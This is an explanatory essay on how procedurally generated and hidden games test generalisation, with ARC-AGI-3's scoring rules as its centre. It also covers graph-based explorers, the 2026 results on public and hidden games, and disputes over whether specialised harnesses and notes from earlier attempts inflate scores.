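*Procedural generation* makes new levels easy to produce. A program builds each level from a random number, and researchers train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Cobbe, Hesse, Hilton and Schulman introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 games with levels generated this way, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

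One of their experiments imitated Atari by always starting agents from the same first level and taking them through the rest in a fixed order. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then tested them on levels in random order, they did so badly that they had evidently learned almost nothing general about the game. Other agents trained on a larger, shuffled set of levels. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones.

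Levels from one generator can still be too alike. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, suspects that its first two benchmarks had a similar weakness. Each puzzle requires a solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test puzzles are secret. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until little in the secret set is new. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering when the prompt had not mentioned it. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but not that anyone had trained it on huge numbers of imitations.

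### How ARC-AGI-3 hides and checks its games

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing happens between actions, so quick reactions don't matter.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that the games are deterministic, so a stored winning sequence would work again. The designers rely on this determinism for quality control when they replay recorded games to check that each one ends in the same win or loss.

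To prevent this, the Foundation keeps most of the games secret:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration only |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official scores of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The ARC Prize competition |

The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics. By their test, two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

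Before accepting a game, the designers also check that random play won't win it. Their software builds a graph of each level, with a node for each distinct game state and an edge for each action that leads from one state to another. It identifies each state by a code calculated from the screen and the game's hidden variables. Two different routes to the same state therefore end at the same node, whereas the Brute's tree would put them at separate nodes.

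If the graph is complete, it gives the exact probability that random play wins. A winning state has a value of 1 and a losing state 0. The value of any other state is the average of the values of the states its actions lead to. If the graph is incomplete, counting every unexplored branch as a loss gives a lower bound on the probability, and counting every one as a win gives an upper bound. The designers accept a level only if random play wins it at most once in 10,000 attempts, but they are more lenient with the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In the public game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

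### Charging for every action

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by how few actions it needs, compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the designers rank those who finished it by their number of actions and take the middle one as the baseline. If there are two in the middle, they take the one who needed more actions. If that person needed *h* actions and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for the level is

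*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Only actions in the game count. An agent can reason or run its own programs for as long as it likes between moves.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An unfinished level scores zero. The game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished, so great efficiency on the early levels can't make up for failing the later ones. (The Foundation states that a level can earn at most 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15 and so allows about 132%.)

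Take a game with six levels, so that the weights add up to 21. An agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, which gives

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/21 = 4.75/21, or about 23%

Without the squaring, it would have earned 31%. Official runs also stop the agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, because by then it could earn at most 4% for that level.

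A score of 100% is well above what most people achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The rule can rank agents very differently from a count of finished levels. Karten's *Continual Harness* compares two agents built on the same language model. The first finished 70 levels of the public games and scored 8.25%. The second finished 64 but scored 20.54%, because it averaged only 1.48 times as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it finished, while the first averaged 15.3 times as many. These averages exaggerate the difference, since only the second agent had to stop at five times the baseline. But levels finished beyond that limit add almost nothing to the score, so the limit explains little of the gap in scores.

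Go-Explore's search would score almost zero under this rule. Without domain knowledge, it took an average of 640 million frames, or 160 million actions, to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. If a person needed 5,000 actions, the search would have used 32,000 times as many and would score about one billionth. Counting the actions it skipped by loading saved states would lower the score further.

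If the benchmark counted only the final playthrough, however, the stored route might score close to 100%. Counting actions therefore works only if the agent cannot explore the game beforehand, which is why the hidden games matter. The Foundation demonstrated this by publishing a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human solutions.

### A graph-based explorer

An agent can also build a graph of states while it plays. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, did this for a preview version of the benchmark with six games, three of them hidden. Their program uses no neural network and learns nothing that it could apply to another level. It works as follows:

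1. It divides the screen into patches of a single colour and masks anything that looks like a status bar. Otherwise a counter of remaining moves would make every screen look new.
2. It turns the rest of the image into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the image is the same. If the code has come up before, the program treats the state as one it already knows.
3. If the current state has untested actions, it tries one at random, starting with the most promising group. In games played by clicking, these are clicks on patches whose size, shape and colour suggest a button.
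4. If none are left, it takes the shortest known path to a state that has some.
5. Once it has tested every promising action it can reach, it moves on to the next group.

The program tries each action once in each state and records the result as permanent. This is safe only because the games are deterministic. If an action could have two outcomes, the program would probably record only one, and its paths back to earlier states would sometimes lead elsewhere. Rudakov and colleagues say it would also fail if the screen did not show everything that matters. The designers' own graph avoids this problem because their software can read the hidden variables.

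With 4,000 actions per game, the graph explorer finished 19 of the 52 levels, and random play finished nine. An agent based on the language model GPT-4.1 was scored only on the hidden games, where it finished five levels, compared with six for random play and ten for the graph explorer. In full eight-hour runs, which allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, the graph explorer finished a median of 30 levels.

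The program came third in the official contest, completing only 12 hidden levels, compared with a median of 16 in the researchers' own runs. When an action restarted the level, the program did not mark that action as tested, so it could keep choosing the same action and restarting the level.

The explorer is similar to Go-Explore in outline but differs at almost every step:

| Step | Go-Explore's original search | Graph explorer |
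|---|---|---|
| Recognising a place | Groups similar states into one cell | Requires an identical screen, apart from the status bar |
| Remembering it | Stores the best route from the start | Stores every tested action and where it led |
| Choosing where to resume | Picks a cell at random, favouring promising ones | Picks the nearest state with untested actions |
| Returning | Loads a saved state | Plays along the shortest known path |
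| Exploring | Takes up to 100 mostly repeated random actions | Tries one untested action |
| Afterwards | Trains a network to cope with randomness | Nothing |

Go-Explore's cells let it search a game with far more states than it could store, but they can merge places whose differences matter, as happened in Pitfall. The explorer never merges two screens that differ outside the status bar, so its graph can become enormous. One extra object that can stand in 100 positions multiplies the number of states by up to 100, and two such objects multiply it by up to 10,000. The explorer got stuck for this reason from level 3 of ls20 and level 6 of another public game, ft09.

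The preview ranked agents by levels finished and used the number of actions only to break ties, so it barely penalised exhaustive search. Under the much stricter 2026 rules, if a person needs 20 actions for a level, an official run ends after 100. In a game with four arrow keys, that is enough to try every key in at most 25 states, even if the agent never has to return to an earlier state.

Many of the stronger agents of 2026 search outside the game, where their actions are not counted. They write a program that imitates the game, check it against everything they have seen so far, and then search for a winning plan inside it. Go-Explore, by contrast, needed someone to supply an emulator.

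*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes one such agent. It accepts its program imitating the game only if the program reproduces every recorded move and reward. If the same action on the same kind of object seems to have two different effects, the agent concludes that it has overlooked something, such as the object's colour, and designs an experiment to find out. This reasoning also depends on determinism, because in a stochastic game the two effects might differ by chance.

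### Public and hidden scores during 2026

The best public-set scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* rose from 50.2% in March to 63.1% in May, 78.4% on 1 July and 100% on 29 July. Developers report these scores themselves, and ARC Prize does not normally check them.

Official scores on hidden games were far lower for most of that time. The best model scored 0.5% in March. In July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

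Part of this gap comes from the *harness*, the software that shows a model the game, stores its notes and passes on its actions. Several developers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it possible to separate the causes roughly:

| Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Official | 7.8% |
| Public | Official | 13.3% |
| Public | OpenAI's, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories | 38.3% |
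| Public | Agno's, without earlier notes | 96.15% |
| Public | Agno's, with notes from earlier attempts | 100% |

Moving from hidden to public games under the same harness nearly doubled the score, while changing the harness raised it about sevenfold. But the harnesses with the highest scores were tested only on public games, which their developers could study, so some of that sevenfold gain might disappear on hidden games.

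The last two rows come from *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), a post by a company that sells software for building agents. The company's agent writes a manual for each game as it plays, recording rules, dangers and guesses. A "cold" run starts each game with an empty manual, while a "warm" run starts with the manual from earlier attempts at the same game. Two of the three warm runs scored 100%, and the third scored 94.81%, slightly below the cold run.

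Weaker models gained much more. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33% cold and 96.42% in its better run with GPT-5.6's manuals, and Grok 4.6 rose from 37.40% to 89.31%.

Bedi's team obtained official scorecards by replaying each finished run on ARC Prize's server. Because the games are deterministic, the replay earns the same score as the original. Such a scorecard proves that the action sequence wins, but does not show how the agent found it.

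Some published comparisons mix scores from public and hidden games. Courtis and colleagues report that their method raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4%. The lower figure matches the model's score on the official leaderboard, which uses hidden games, while the higher one comes from public games. Their test of one component is more informative because it uses only public games. Removing the part that directs experiments towards uncertain effects lowered the score by 20 points.

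NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% again matches an official hidden-set score, but ARC Prize's results include no 100% score until November, so this comparison may have the same flaw.

In September the gap between public and hidden scores nearly closed. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games when ARC Prize let it keep its private reasoning between moves, using what it calls a provider adapter. In the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write, the best score was 62.7%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives newer figures from the results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December:

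| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results list. The list does not name the harness, but its scores for the other three models match their scores with the adapter. The list therefore makes progress since July look somewhat faster than it was. It shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.78% to 100%, but without the adapter they rose to 70.3%.

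Stored routes probably don't explain these scores, since the models should not have seen the games before. Exhaustive search doesn't explain them either, since GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, once a frontier model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

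Companies could still have trained their models on imitations of the games, and the Foundation acknowledges a small risk that semi-private games leak when it tests models over the internet. It guards the fully private set more closely, and Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on that set with 72.56%. Entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so the lower score does not mean the semi-private results came from leaks.

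### Whether a specialised harness is overfitting

The Foundation wants its official scores to measure a model's general intelligence, so it excludes harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3. It argues that a person who walks into its testing centre has no special preparation, and that a score that depends on such a harness partly measures the intelligence of the engineers who built it. It distinguishes agents fitted to particular games, such as the program that replays human solutions, from agents fitted to this type of game in general.

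As evidence, the Foundation describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three that the harnesses targeted. The Foundation concludes that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones, but this example shows that a harness can help a lot on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another.

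The competition provides better evidence that systems specialised for ARC-AGI-3 can generalise without memorising its games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agent tests ideas about a game with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games. Tufa Labs also entered an ARC-AGI-3 competition, and its system earned nearly three quarters of the available score on games that no entrant had seen.

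OpenAI had a different objection, that the official harness was unfair. The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI's own products already used the two settings that tripled the model's public score. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores with and without such settings.

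Notes from earlier attempts are harder to defend as part of the same test. Bedi compares them to the documentation a company gives a new employee, who isn't expected to rediscover everything. He also argues that the manuals contain understanding rather than stored solutions. Gemini still gets stuck on the sixth level of lf52, the most thoroughly documented game. In another game, it used GPT-5.6's description of a path to find a shorter one.

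Both examples suggest that Gemini did more than copy a list of moves, but neither shows that the manuals would help with a game they don't describe. Bedi could test this by giving a model the manuals for some games and scoring it on others.

Karten's agent also relies heavily on saved routines, which supply 62% of its actions. But it wrote them all during the run being scored, so its action count includes the exploration behind them. The 100% score for Bedi's first warm run counts that run's 7,891 actions but not the 9,422 used in the cold run before it.
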